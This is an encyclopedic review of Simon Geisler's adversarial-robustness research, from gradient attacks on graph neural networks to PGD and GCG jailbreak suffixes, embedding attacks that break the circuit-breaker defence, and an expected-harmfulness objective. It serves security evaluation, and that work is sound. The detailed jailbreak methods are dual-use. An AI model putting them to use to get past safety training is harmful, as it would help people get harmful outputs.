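# Simon Geisler on gradient-based adversarial attacks against large language models

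## Geisler's early work on attacking graph neural networks, 2020–2023

Simon Geisler is a machine learning researcher who builds attacks on neural networks to test how far they can be trusted. He worked for some years as a data scientist at Bosch, then did his doctoral research in Stephan Günnemann's group at the Technical University of Munich (TUM), which now lists him among the group's alumni. *Adversarial Robustness of Graph Transformers* (Foth, Gosch and colleagues, 2024), which he coauthored, gives his newer affiliation as Google Research. He is best known for attacks that use the target model's own gradients. The first targeted models that classify linked data such as citation networks, and later ones targeted large language models. He and his coauthors adapted projected gradient descent to prompts in 2024, and in 2025 they proposed optimising the expected harmfulness of a model's own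 answers. ML Anthology's bibliography page *Geisler, Simon* lists 24 publications from 2020 to 2025, all with coauthors.

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered to make a model give a wrong or unwanted output. Robustness is how well a model keeps its intended behaviour on inputs chosen to break it. Unlike test accuracy, which is an average over ordinary inputs, robustness concerns the worst input within some limit. A researcher has to search for that input to estimate robustness, and this search is called an attack.

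Geisler's early papers mostly conduct this search on graphs, which are sets of nodes connected by links called edges. In the usual test case, the nodes are scientific papers, the edges are citations, and the model has to assign each paper to a subject. A graph neural network (GNN) does this by message passing. Each node collects numerical summaries from its neighbours and combines them with its own, typically as a weighted average, and the process repeats for a few rounds. The graph convolutional network (GCN) is a simple and very common kind of GNN. It is vulnerable because anyone who adds a false citation can add a summary of their choosing to another paper's average.

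### Attack as optimisation

A graph's edges are recorded in a table A, with a 1 where two nodes share an edge and a 0 where they don't. X holds the nodes' features, and f is the trained model. The attacker looks for the altered table Ã that maximises L(f(Ã, X)) subject to ‖Ã − A‖₀ ≤ Δ, where L measures the model's error, ‖Ã − A‖₀ counts the flipped entries and Δ is the most the attacker may flip. A local attack targets one node, while a global attack uses one shared set of flips to lower accuracy across all the test nodes.

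All this assumes a white-box attack, by someone who knows the model's parameters and code. Few real adversaries know that much, but Geisler, Schmidt and colleagues (2021) argue in *Robustness of Graph Neural Networks at Scale* that the assumption makes sense for a defender, because the white-box attacker is the most powerful and therefore the right one for assessing worst-case behaviour or how well a defence works. An adaptive attack is a white-box attack that its designer has also fitted to the particular model and defence under test.

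With n nodes there are on the order of 2 to the power n² possible graphs, too many to try. The standard solution is a continuous relaxation, which Kaidi Xu and colleagues applied to graph attacks in 2019. The attacker gives each entry a number between 0 and 1, the probability of flipping it, instead of deciding outright whether to flip it. A fractional citation has no real-world meaning, but the model can still compute with it, and the loss now has a gradient, which gives the rate at which the loss would grow if an entry's number went up slightly.

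Projected gradient descent (PGD) then alternates between a step up the gradient (ascent, despite the name) and a projection back to the nearest point within the budget. Suppose three candidate flips have values of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.2 after a step, and the budget is one flip. The projection subtracts the same amount from each, stopping at zero, until they add up to 1. Subtracting 0.3 leaves 0.6, 0.4 and 0. At the end, the attacker samples actual flips from the final probabilities several times and keeps the most damaging sample within the budget. This can weaken the attack, since a model that fails on fractional edges may not fail on whole ones.

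### Graphs with millions of nodes

This method needs too much memory on large graphs. To compute a gradient for an edge that doesn't exist yet, the attack has to store a number for it, so a graph with n nodes requires a table of n² entries. PubMed, a citation graph that researchers in the field often treated as large, has 19,717 nodes and therefore about 389 million entries. At four bytes each, the entries take up 1.56 GB, and an attack on the full table, with its gradients and intermediate results, takes about 20 GB. A graph with ten times as many nodes would need a hundred times the memory. Geisler and colleagues extrapolated that the older methods would need roughly one exabyte (10¹⁸ bytes) for a graph of 111 million nodes.

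Their alternative, Projected Randomized Block Coordinate Descent (PR-BCD), avoids storing the whole table. It can do this because a budget of Δ flips leaves nearly every entry of the solution at zero. The algorithm draws a random block of b entries, starts them all at probability zero, and computes gradients only for those entries. After the gradient step and the projection, many of them are back at zero. The algorithm replaces these with new random entries and keeps the rest. If more than half of the block is still above zero, it drops the entries with the lowest probabilities until half the block is free for new candidates. After a set number of rounds, the resampling stops, and the remaining rounds fine-tune the entries that are left. Memory beyond what the model itself needs grows with b, which the user chooses, rather than with n².

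PR-BCD can work even though most of the possible edges in a large graph never enter a block, because the attacker needs only enough harmful edges, not the best ones. On small graphs, where the two can be compared, it did about as well as the full-table attack over a wide range of block sizes, and occasionally better. Block size mattered more on larger graphs, though longer runs could strengthen the attack there.

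The global attacks scaled to a product graph of about 2.5 million nodes, where changing roughly 2% of the edges pushed accuracy below 60%, the level of a model that ignores the graph. The local attacks scaled to the graph with 111 million nodes and fitted into 11 GB of memory. There they targeted PPRGo, a network built for huge graphs that replaces the repeated rounds of message passing with a single round weighted by PageRank-style scores. Undefended models were more fragile on these graphs than on the small ones, and much smaller attack budgets were enough to change the model's prediction for almost every attacked node.

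### What to maximise

Accuracy gives an attacker no useful gradient, because it stays flat until a prediction flips and then jumps. Attackers therefore optimise a smooth surrogate loss instead. The usual choice was cross entropy, −log p, where p is the probability that the model assigns to the correct class. Cross entropy is often good enough for attacking a single node, but it works poorly when many nodes share one attack budget.

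An attack that uses cross entropy as its loss can put more weight on nodes the model already misclassifies than on nodes it only just classifies correctly. The gradient of cross entropy with respect to the true class's score, before the model converts scores into probabilities, has size 1 − p, where p is the true class's probability. A misclassified node with p = 0.1 therefore has a gradient of size 0.90, twice the 0.45 of a correctly classified node with p = 0.55.

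Geisler and colleagues proposed the tanh margin instead: tanh(z_wrong − z_true), where z_wrong and z_true are the scores of the best wrong class and the true class. With two classes, the difference equals log((1 − p)/p), which is about 2.20 for the first node and −0.20 for the second. The slope of tanh at a point m is 1 − tanh²(m), or about 0.05 for the first node and 0.96 for the second. The attack therefore puts nearly all its effort into the second node, where it can still turn a correct answer into a wrong one. The Carlini–Wagner loss, another popular choice, ignores nodes that are already wrong but has the same slope for all the others, so it would put as much effort into a third node, classified correctly with probability 0.99, as into the second.

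| True-class probability | Cross entropy | Carlini–Wagner | Tanh margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 (already wrong) | 0.90 | 0 | 0.05 |
| 0.55 (barely right) | 0.45 | 1 | 0.96 |
| 0.99 (safely right) | 0.01 | 1 | below 0.001 |

An attacker with the Carlini–Wagner loss can, in the worst case, spend everything on confident nodes without flipping a single one.

An obvious fix is to keep cross entropy but count only the nodes that are still classified correctly. This worked very well for a greedy attack, which flips the edges with the largest gradients and leaves them flipped. On PubMed, accuracy fell twice as far as with plain cross entropy. The change hardly helped with PGD, which Geisler and colleagues attributed partly to the projection. Once a node is misclassified, its edges receive no more gradient, but the projection keeps reducing their weights every round until the node is classified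 correctly again. The tanh margin still provides a small gradient after the node crosses the decision boundary, so the node stays misclassified.

Florian Tramèr and colleagues, who work on image models, call a loss consistent if better values always mean a stronger attack. Cross entropy is not consistent. Lowering the first node's correct-class probability from 0.1 to 0.01 raises cross entropy by 2.3 without changing any prediction, while lowering the second's from 0.55 to 0.45 raises it by only 0.2, even though the model now misclassifies that node. Averaged over many nodes, the tanh margin isn't strictly consistent either, since it can grow while several nodes move towards the boundary without crossing it. But tanh levels off at 1, so a node that is already misclassified can add little more to the total.

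### Problems where the right answer is known

Even with a better loss, it is unclear whether a model is wrong when its prediction changes after an attacker rewires a paper's citations. Enough rewiring may change the correct label, and people can't check this by looking at the graph, as they can check that an altered photograph still shows a cat.

Geisler, Sommer and colleagues avoid the difficulty in *Generalization of Neural Combinatorial Solvers Through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness* (2021, published at ICLR 2022) by using puzzles with provable answers. One is satisfiability, or SAT, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to a logical formula's variables makes the formula true. The formula is a list of clauses, each of which needs at least one true entry, as in "(x or y or not z) and (x or z)". Setting x and z to true and y to false solves it. Someone who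 knows this solution can delete y from the first clause, or add "not y" to the second, and the formula stays solvable as long as every clause keeps at least one entry that the solution makes true. An unsolvable formula stays unsolvable if any number of entries are deleted, provided no clause ends up empty, or if whole clauses are added, because neither change can make it easier to satisfy.

The other puzzle is the travelling-salesman problem, the search for the shortest tour through a set of cities. If P and Q are neighbours on the best tour, inserting a new city Z between them adds a detour of length d(P,Z) + d(Z,Q) − d(P,Q). If the detour would be longer for every other pair of cities, the new best tour is the old one with Z inserted between P and Q. In both puzzles the attacker knows the correct answer after every change without solving the altered problem, so any output that differs from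 it is an error. Accuracy and robustness also can't conflict in principle here, as they often do in image recognition, because a perfect solver would have both.

The main target was NeuroSAT, a GNN that Daniel Selsam and colleagues had trained to decide whether a formula is solvable. It was right on 89% of ordinary test formulas. The attack brought its accuracy on solvable formulas below 50% by altering 0.2% of the entries, and below 20% when allowed to alter up to 5%. Random alterations had almost no effect. Geisler and colleagues conclude that moderate changes fool NeuroSAT on the overwhelming majority of instances. That describes the solvable formulas better than the unsolvable ones, where deleting entries succeeded in about 30% of cases. Travelling-salesman models were also vulnerable. Adding five cities pushed one model's tours more than 2% above the optimum, close to the result of a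 simple textbook heuristic on unaltered problems.

Geisler and his co-authors also tried adversarial training, in which a model learns from attacked examples as well as ordinary ones. Ten extra rounds of this raised NeuroSAT's accuracy under attack from 50% to 54%, and from 39% to 44% on larger formulas. Accuracy on unaltered formulas also rose slightly, including from 64% to 67% on formulas with 100 to 300 variables, well beyond the sizes it had trained on. A control model given 10% more ordinary training data gained almost nothing under attack, so the improvement was not just due to more data. Still, the gains were small, and NeuroSAT remained far from robust. The researchers suspect that the training formulas were too easy or contained superficial clues, but they also allow that the network may lack the capacity to do better.

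### Putting the defences to the test

Defences for GNNs had meanwhile multiplied, some of them Geisler's. The Soft Median, from the 2021 paper on large graphs, replaces the average in message passing. Suppose a node's neighbours send the values 1, 2, 2 and 3, and a false neighbour sends 50. The mean is 11.6, while the median is 2. The Soft Median takes a weighted average in which each neighbour's weight shrinks exponentially with its distance from the median, so the 50 counts for practically nothing and the result stays at 2. A temperature setting adjusts it between the ordinary mean and the single neighbour closest to the median. Unlike a hard median, it is smooth enough to train through, and roughly half of the neighbours must be false before they can shift the result arbitrarily far. An earlier version from 2020, the Soft Medoid, compared every pair of neighbours and so needed more memory.

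With 10% of the edges of a small citation graph changed, an undefended GCN lost about 20 percentage points of accuracy and PPRGo with a Soft Median lost about 5. This comparison may overstate the defence's benefit, because Geisler and colleagues computed the changes against an undefended GCN and then transferred them to the defended model. Against local attacks on the 111-million-node graph, the defence cut the attacker's success rate from around 90% to 30%, and on the product graph from 90% to 1%. Geisler and colleagues also ran direct attacks, and warned that their defence, like most, could give a false sense of robustness.

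A year later, Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues (2023) examined how far such warnings applied to the field as a whole in *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?*, a paper for the 2022 NeurIPS conference. They sorted 49 published defences into categories and, before running any experiments, picked seven to attack, including the Soft Median. These were usually the most cited of their kind. Almost all the original evaluations had used transferred attacks, which show only that a defence stops changes designed for another model. Mujkanovic and colleagues first tuned each defence's settings to favour robustness, so that none would fail because of a poor configuration, and then attacked each with a method designed for it.

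Robustness, measured by adding up accuracy over a range of attack budgets, was on average 40% lower than under the transferred attacks. Almost half of the defences did worse than an undefended GCN, and most of the others made little difference. The Soft Median and GRAND kept an advantage in some settings, but a smaller one than their inventors had reported. The Soft Median's advantage shrank even though the 2021 paper had already attacked it directly, one of only two such exceptions that the new study names.

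SVD-GCN failed most severely. This defence replaces the graph's adjacency matrix with a low-rank approximation before the model uses it, because a well-known earlier attack tended to leave its traces in the fine detail that the approximation removes. Ordinary attacks waste their allowed changes on edges that this filter then deletes, and gradients through the filter are too unstable to use. For the search, the team therefore kept the filtered clean graph fixed and added each candidate change to it, weighted by how well the change would survive filtering, which gave usable gradients. The resulting changes reduced the real SVD-GCN's accuracy to below 24% on one citation graph with 2% of the edges altered. The team took three days to develop a first working version of this attack, and half an hour to develop one against another defence, Jaccard-GCN.

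Geisler and his co-authors developed a six-step method from this experience. The tester works out how the defence operates, probes it with attacks that need little computation, and then runs a gradient attack on the defended model itself. The tester then fixes any gradients that vanish, explode or don't exist, replaces cross entropy with a better loss, and tunes the attack's settings. Simplified stand-ins may be used only to search for an attack, and the final score must come from testing it on the intact defence.

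Even the new figures are only upper bounds on robustness, because a better attack might succeed where these failed. Nearly all the figures also come from two small citation graphs. Mujkanovic and colleagues conclude that whoever proposes a defence should bear the burden of proof and make a reasonable effort to break it first.

In *Adversarial Training for Graph Neural Networks*, Gosch, Geisler and colleagues (2023) traced most of the earlier reported gains from adversarial training to tests on nodes that the models had already seen in training. On unseen nodes, however, a more flexible GNN trained this way beat a standard GCN by 24.8 percentage points with a quarter of the edges perturbed. Foth and colleagues, whose study appeared in a journal in 2025, built the first adaptive attacks on graph transformers, which let every node draw on every other. They found that changing 2% of the edges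 could halve a model's accuracy. Adversarial training again helped the more flexible design, making one of the most fragile of these transformers far more robust than a GCN trained the same way.

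## Projected gradient descent against language models, 2024

Geisler and his co-authors turned next to large language models, where the attacker again can only make whole changes, not partial ones. A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary of tens of thousands of entries. Given the tokens so far, it computes a probability for every possible next token. A program picks one, appends it and repeats. Developers usually train chat models further to refuse certain requests. A jailbreak is a prompt that makes such a model answer a request it should refuse.

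### Searching one token at a time

People found most early jailbreaks by trying out wordings by hand. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) automated the search. Its attack, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), leaves the user's request unchanged and appends a 20-token suffix, which need not make sense to a reader.

To optimise the suffix, the attacker needs a measure of how well it works. Zou and colleagues chose the affirmative objective, which measures how likely the model is to begin with one fixed, compliant sentence. If a model refuses to share soup recipes, for example, the attacker looks for a suffix that makes "Sure, here is a recipe for soup" a likely opening, hoping that a model that has started to comply will carry on. The loss is again cross entropy, −log p, but p is now the product of the probabilities of the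 sentence's tokens, each given the ones before it. For a target of three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, p is 0.36 and the loss is about 1.02. The target repeats the request because, if it were only "Sure", a suffix telling the model to forget the question and tell a joke would satisfy the objective just as well.

With 20 positions and a vocabulary of 32,000, there are 640,000 possible single-token swaps, too many to try at every step. GCG uses the gradient to estimate how much each swap would lower the loss. It draws 512 swaps at random from those with the best estimates, runs the model on each, and keeps the one with the lowest actual loss. Zou and colleagues repeated this for 500 steps, so one suffix took about 256,000 runs of the model.

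GCG found prompts that produced an exact target string in 88% of cases on Vicuna 7B, an open chat model with 7 billion parameters, and in 57% on Llama 2. Some suffixes built on open models also worked on closed models the attackers couldn't inspect. With several suffixes to try, the attackers succeeded on 87% of test requests to GPT-3.5 but only 2% to Claude 2. Two older methods that rely on gradient descent throughout, GBDA and PEZ, produced no exact matches on either Vicuna or Llama 2.

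By early 2024, ordinary gradient descent worked well on images but seemed to fail on text, and token-by-token search looked necessary. In *Attacking Large Language Models with Projected Gradient Descent*, Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues (2024) wrote that such searches typically take more than 100,000 model calls. That is too many for large safety evaluations and for adversarial training, which needs new attacks as the model changes. They set out to make gradient descent work on text.

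### What GBDA does differently

Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers*, had designed GBDA for models that classify text, and it cut those models' accuracy to below 10% in almost all their tests. At each position in the text, GBDA keeps an adjustable score for every token in the vocabulary. It adds random noise to the scores and applies the softmax function, which exponentiates them and divides each result by the total, giving positive weights that add up to 1. The model then receives the weighted average of the vectors that normally stand for single tokens. This average changes smoothly with the scores, so gradient descent can improve them. Once the scores are trained, the attacker draws real tokens from the resulting probabilities, and draws again if the first attempt fails.

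One drawback of softmax is that it never gives a weight of exactly zero. Scores of 0.9, 0.5 and −0.1 become weights of about 0.49, 0.33 and 0.18, and in a real vocabulary thousands of tokens with small weights can contribute to the blend. A temperature setting can make each noisy sample look almost like a single token, but Geisler and colleagues point out that this doesn't push the underlying probabilities towards one token. The attack can end with the probability still spread over several tokens, and a combination drawn from them may not work even if the blend did.

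### One step with three tokens

The new attack reuses the relaxation that Geisler had applied to graphs. At each position, every token in the vocabulary gets a weight between 0 and 1, and the weights add up to 1. The set of all such weights is a probability simplex. For a three-token vocabulary, it is a triangle whose corners are the real tokens and whose other points are blends. A 20-token suffix is represented by 20 points, and projected gradient descent (PGD) can move all of them at every step, while GCG changes one token at a time.

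Suppose a gradient step, this time down the loss, changes the weights of three tokens, A, B and C, at one position to (0.9, 0.5, −0.1). The weights add up to 1.3 and one is negative, so the point is outside the triangle. The simplex projection brings it back by the same subtraction as on graphs, except that each position now has its own budget of exactly 1. C's weight becomes 0, so the amount subtracted from each of the other two is (0.9 + 0.5 − 1)/2 = 0.2, which gives (0.7, 0.3, 0).

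This is still a blend, and a model's output for 70% A and 30% B may be a poor guide to its output for A alone. An entropy projection therefore limits how mixed the weights can be, as measured by the Gini index, which is 1 minus the sum of the squared weights. The index is 0 for a single token and 0.5 for an even blend of two. For the 70/30 blend, it is 1 − 0.49 − 0.09 = 0.42.

Suppose the target index is 0.30. Among blends of A and B, the index falls as the point moves away from the even blend, (0.5, 0.5, 0). For k tokens with nonzero weights, the squared distance from their even blend is 1 − 1/k minus the index. An index of 0.30 therefore requires a distance of √(1 − 0.5 − 0.30), or about 0.447, but the current point is only 0.283 from the even blend. The projection keeps the direction and multiplies the distance by 1.58, which gives about (0.816, 0.184, 0). If the point had already been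 at least 0.447 away, the projection would not have moved it.

With more tokens in the blend, the stretch can push a weight below zero. The algorithm then repeats the simplex projection, which may leave the blend more mixed than the target allows, and relies on later rounds to correct this. It also applies the entropy projection weakly at first, so that the search can explore more widely before settling on particular tokens.

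Finally, the attack rounds each position to the token with the largest weight, in this case A, and runs the model on the resulting prompt. If the loss is the lowest so far, the attack stores that prompt. The next gradient step still starts from the blend, so rounding doesn't discard B's weight. If many iterations pass without improvement, the attack restarts from the best stored prompt.

PGD can also vary the length of the suffix. In each layer of the model, attention updates a token's vector with a weighted average over the tokens up to that point. The attack gives each suffix token j a number m_j between 0 (hidden) and 1 (unchanged). It adds log m_j to the score that determines the token's attention weight, which multiplies the weight by m_j before the weights are rescaled to add up to 1. If two tokens would otherwise receive half the attention each, setting the second one's number to 0.5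 changes the shares to two thirds and one third. Gradient descent adjusts these numbers along with the token weights, so it can add or remove tokens gradually.

### The 2024 test

Geisler and colleagues tested PGD, GCG and GBDA against Vicuna 7B and two versions of Falcon 7B, one of them trained to follow instructions. They used 100 randomly chosen prompts from the jailbreaking task of Zou and colleagues. On all three models, PGD reached a given probability of the target sentence faster than GCG, by up to a factor of ten. GBDA barely reached a meaningful probability.

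On Vicuna they also reported the attack success rate (ASR), the share of requests for which they scored an attack as successful. After 60 seconds per prompt, the ASR was 87% for PGD, 83% for GCG and 40% for GBDA. The gap between PGD and GCG is four prompts in a hundred, too few to show that PGD is the stronger attack. The gap between PGD and GBDA is much harder to attribute to chance, and GBDA was not neglected in tuning, since the team tried 256 configurations of it and 128 of PGD.

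The 60 seconds per prompt is an average, because PGD attacked 25 prompts in parallel and the team divided the total time by 25. A batch therefore took 25 minutes, and someone attacking a single prompt would not see the same speed-up. For anyone evaluating a model on hundreds of prompts, the average is the relevant figure. On that basis, PGD made 28.2 steps per second and GCG 0.3, or roughly 1,700 steps against 18 in the time allowed. GCG swaps one token per step, so 18 steps are too few to change every token in a 20-token suffix. GCG still scored 83%, which suggests that Vicuna was an easy target or that the scoring was generous.

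The scoring was probably generous. It followed the pattern matching of Zou and colleagues, which counts an attack as successful if the response contains none of a list of phrases typical of refusals. The version printed in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023) has about 30 entries, among them "Sorry", "I cannot" and "illegal". This rule counts nonsense as a success and a fully compliant answer containing the word "illegal" as a failure. Tan, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* that phrase-based scoring consistently gave higher success rates than a language model's judgement of the whole response. The main measure in the 2024 paper, the probability of the target sentence, avoids this problem, but a model can open with the target sentence and then refuse to continue.

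The team also tuned the attacks on 50 of the same 100 prompts, using Vicuna, so the Vicuna results may overstate how well both PGD and GBDA work. The Falcon results are a somewhat better check because the team did no tuning on those models, although the prompts were the same. Because of memory limits, GCG tried 256 candidate swaps per step on Vicuna and 160 on Falcon, rather than the original 512, so each step took less compute but was less thorough.

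An ablation, in which researchers switch off parts of a method to see what each contributes, gave less support to the more elaborate components. On Vicuna, the mean cross entropy was 0.092 with neither the flexible length nor the entropy projection, 0.085 with the flexible length alone, and 0.078 with both. The standard errors were between 0.009 and 0.014, so the ranges overlap. Since p = exp(−cross entropy), the whole improvement raises the target's probability from about 91% to 92.5%. Geisler and colleagues conclude that most of the gain over GBDA comes from the choice of relaxation, and that the other two components can help further. The numbers fit the first conclusion well, but the second is still only a possibility, and the team didn't report results for the entropy projection without the flexible length.

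On one example prompt for Falcon, the projections narrowed the search from about 65,000 possible tokens per position to about 10. Even then, PGD sometimes needed many iterations before rounding its blend of tokens to real ones produced a better prompt. Finding an effective blend is still much easier than finding an effective sequence of real tokens.

### Later comparisons

Vicuna and Falcon were small models even in 2024, and by late 2026 they are old. Later tests have included newer models, but those comparing PGD with GCG have used only models with 8 billion parameters or fewer. Tan and colleagues showed in 2025 that GCG can succeed against a larger model, with 20 billion parameters.

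A group at Florida State University ran two comparisons with gradient attacks of its own. Chacko, Biswas and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models Using Regularized Relaxation*, optimised the token vectors directly while pulling them towards the average vector, which keeps them close to real tokens. Biswas, Nishino and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Attack on Large Language Models using Exponentiated Gradient Descent*, kept the simplex but multiplied the weights instead of adding to them, then rescaled them to add up to 1, so they needed no simplex projection. Both papers used 50 requests from each of four collections, and counted an attack as successful only if two judges, both language models, rated the response as harmful. These are the success rates in percent, at the more lenient of the two thresholds they reported:

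| Model (7B) | GCG | PGD | Exponentiated gradient | Regularized relaxation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 13.5 | 8.5 | 20.5 | 38.0 |
| Vicuna | 25.5 | 29.5 | 31.5 | 63.0 |
| Mistral | 49.5 | 46.0 | 60.0 | 67.0 |
| Falcon | 47.5 | 25.0 | 50.5 | 54.5 |
| MPT | 43.0 | 24.5 | 45.5 | 52.0 |

PGD trails GCG on four of the five models, badly on two of them. But the GCG and PGD figures are identical in the two papers, so they count as only one test of PGD. The group gave every attack the same number of steps, although a GCG step evaluates hundreds of candidates and a PGD step needs only a few runs of the model. The comparison therefore provides little evidence for or against Geisler and colleagues' claim, which was about speed. The Florida group found GCG by far the slowest of the attacks it timed. The exponentiated-gradient paper leaves out regularized relaxation, the group's own earlier method,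 which had scored higher on all five models.

The Florida researchers also had to write their own version of PGD, because they found no public code. Tim Beyer and colleagues at TU Munich included this form of PGD in their testing toolbox, *AdversariaLLM* (2025), and showed that such implementation details can matter a great deal. Correcting how attack software splits text into tokens could raise GCG's success rate by up to 28% with the same model, data and algorithm. One common fault is that an attack finds a sequence of tokens that no typed text would produce, because neighbouring fragments merge into a different token when the software reads the text again. They also warn that researchers often compare attacks under different budgets of time, computation or model calls, and their toolbox records all three.

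Biswas and colleagues repeated the comparison in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attack on Large Language Models* (2025), a longer version of the exponentiated-gradient study, and tried their prompts on other models. The prompts had some success on GPT-3.5 but little on GPT-4o-mini and several versions of Claude. Geisler's group got mixed results for PGD when it used a judge instead of pattern matching. In *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues, 2025), PGD with the affirmative objective beat GCG on Llama 3 (0.57 to 0.35) but lost to it on Llama 2 (0.17 to 0.32).

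The fairest comparison at equal computation is in *Claudini* (2026), a study whose main purpose was to have AI agents write new attacks. It gave more than 30 existing methods the same amount of computation on five models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. The task was to make a model output ten randomly chosen tokens, so there was no refusal to overcome. PGD finished with a mean loss of 4.44 and GCG with 4.43, with PGD ahead on two models and GCG on three. The best existing method, which was derived from GCG, reached 3.23, and the best attacks written by the agents reached 1.85. The researchers had removed the extra weight that PGD normally puts on the first target token, which is useful for jailbreaks but not for random strings, and they caution that a method can rank poorly here and still be good at what it was designed for. Even so, with equal computation, PGD did not show the large speed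 advantage it had in 2024. Its near tie with GCG does contradict the older belief that gradient descent on relaxed tokens can't compete with token-by-token search.

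## Circuit breakers and a new attack objective, 2024–2025

In July 2024 Geisler and Leo Schwinn, a colleague in Günnemann's group, re-tested a defence called circuit breakers. Its inventors had presented it a month earlier and reported that it withstood a wide range of attacks. Schwinn and Geisler strengthened one of those attacks, which then succeeded on every request against both defended models.

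### How circuit breakers work

Each layer of a language model represents every token the model reads or writes as a vector, a list of numbers. Ordinary safety training teaches a model to refuse, but the model can still write harmful text if an attacker gets past the refusal. In *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) set out to disrupt the vectors the model needs to write such text. (Andy Zou had also led the work on GCG.) They argued that these vectors don't depend on which attack led to them, so the defence should work against attacks nobody has thought of yet.

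The training uses one collection of harmful text and one of harmless text. On harmful text, it penalises the cosine similarity between the original model's vectors and those of the model in training. This similarity is 1 if two vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. If the original vector is (3, 4), a new vector of (4, 3) has a similarity of 0.96, so the training keeps pushing it away. At (4, −3) the similarity is 0 and the push stops. On harmless text, the training penalises any distance between the old and new vectors, so that the model stays as useful as before. After training, a model that starts on a harmful answer should lapse into nonsense or a refusal.

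On Llama 3 8B, circuit breakers cut GCG's success rate from 44.5% to 2.5%, and on Mistral 7B from 88.7% to 11.2%. Scores on standard capability tests fell by less than 1%. Circuit breakers also sharply reduced the success of an embedding attack, which directly adjusts the vectors that the model receives as input. Unlike PGD, this attack never has to return to real tokens, so the vectors can take any values. Its success rate fell from 92.1% to 15.7% on Mistral and from 80.4% to 9.6% on Llama 3.

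### The re-test

These low rates looked suspicious because an attacker who can change the input without limit should nearly always succeed. Researchers use this to check attacks on image classifiers. Someone who can change every pixel of a cat photograph can turn it into a photograph of a dog, so if an unlimited attack fails, the search is probably at fault. The check is less decisive for language models, since a model that had lost the ability to write harmful text would resist any input. But the original Llama 3 certainly had that ability, and the attack still failed on about a fifth of the requests, which by itself suggested that the attack was weak.

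Schwinn and Geisler changed how the search takes steps, where it starts, and how many responses they generated for each request. The first two changes required no extra computation and raised the success rate to 57.2% on Mistral and 51.7% on Llama 3. Adding the third raised it to 100% on both.

The third change also altered what the number measures. The original figures counted only one response per request, whereas Schwinn and Geisler scored up to 20 and counted a success if any was harmful. If each response had an independent one-in-five chance of being harmful, at least one of 20 would be harmful 98.8% of the time. This is a sensible measure of what a persistent attacker can get, but it also gives the judge more chances to make a mistake. A judge that wrongly flagged 5% of harmless responses, independently each time, would flag at least one in 20 about 64% of the time. The 57.2% and 51.7%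 are therefore the better figures to compare with the original 15.7% and 9.6%, and they are high enough to show that the first test greatly overstated the defence's robustness.

The stronger attack also completely broke the undefended models, so circuit breakers gave no measurable protection against this attacker. Schwinn and Geisler call the threat unrealistic for closed models, whose users can send text but not vectors. People who have downloaded an open model can send vectors, but they can also simply retrain the model to comply.

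In a small replication, *Accumulating attacks against circuit breaker*, Nafis got a lower figure for the strengthened attack. The original attack on the defended Mistral succeeded 18.3% of the time, close to the published rate, and the strengthened attack, with 20 responses per request, reached 52.8%. Nafis doesn't say whether 52.8% is the share of requests with at least one harmful response or the share of all responses that were harmful. If it is the share of all responses, it may be compatible with 100% of requests getting at least one harmful response. Nafis also checked 250 of the judge's verdicts by hand and found 16% of them wrong.

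Other researchers have confirmed that an attack's success depends heavily on its settings. *Improving Large Language Model Safety with Contrastive Representation Learning* (2025) compares circuit breakers with a similar defence, RepBend, under six configurations of an embedding attack. One configuration succeeded on 2% of requests against circuit breakers and 20% against RepBend, while another succeeded on 12% and 2% respectively, so which defence looked stronger depended on the configuration. *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) counts Schwinn and Geisler's result among those that set the standard for testing new defences of this type.

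Zou and colleagues don't appear to have replied directly to the re-test. They had already called the embedding attack unrealistically strong in their paper, which answers part of the criticism. But they had also used their success against it as evidence that the defence could withstand worst-case attackers. They still claim protection against "powerful unseen attacks" in the abstract of their NeurIPS 2024 version.

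A second re-test from the same month used ordinary text, so the objection that nobody can send vectors to a closed model doesn't apply to it. In *Breaking Circuit Breakers*, Thompson and Sklar (2024) pointed out that the original evaluation had relied on attacks that try to force one kind of opening sentence. They got past the defence by forcing a different opening, and more easily with an attack guided by the model's internal activations. A commenter on the post objected that they had tried openings on a single request and then reported success on that same request. One of the authors replied that the fourth opening had already worked, and still called circuit breakers "a major step forward in adversarial defense".

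Thompson and Sklar also found that the defended Llama 3 refused 38.5% of a set of harmless but suspicious-sounding prompts, up from 4%. Some of its apparent robustness may therefore come from refusing more borderline prompts in general, whether or not they are harmful. Refusals rose much less on ordinary user conversations, where Zou and colleagues measured an increase from 2.2% to 6.2%.

### What the affirmative objective misses

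Geisler's next paper on language models, which appeared at ICML in 2025, also dealt with the forced opening sentence. GCG and PGD had both used the affirmative objective, but a model can give the compliant opening and then not comply. For example, a model asked for a soup recipe it is supposed to withhold might write "Sure, here is a recipe for soup" and then not give one. In one attack that Geisler and colleagues ran on Gemma 1.1 7B, GCG raised the probability of the target opening above 60%, but the model still finished its answer harmlessly.

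The objective can also miss prompts that work. Suppose prompt A gives the target opening a probability of 60%, but the model shares the recipe in only 5% of its responses. Prompt B gives the opening a probability of 10%, but the model shares the recipe in 40% of responses, mostly after openings the attacker hadn't thought of. The affirmative objective ranks A above B. It is not a consistent loss, in the sense used earlier for graphs, and even a perfect search could end with a failed attack. In their plain-language summary, Geisler and colleagues warn that such weak attacks lead people to believe models are safer than they are.

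### Maximising the expected reward

Their replacement scores what the model actually writes. Let x be the prompt, y a response, P(y|x) the probability that the model gives this response, and R(y) a reward between 0 and 1. For jailbreaks, the reward is a judge's harmfulness score. The attacker looks for the prompt that maximises the expected reward,

J(x) = Σ P(y|x) R(y),

where the sum runs over all possible responses. If the judge is well calibrated, so that 80% of the responses it scores at 0.8 are harmful, J(x) is simply the probability of a harmful response. In the soup example, with a reward of 1 for sharing the recipe and 0 otherwise, J is 0.05 for prompt A and 0.40 for prompt B.

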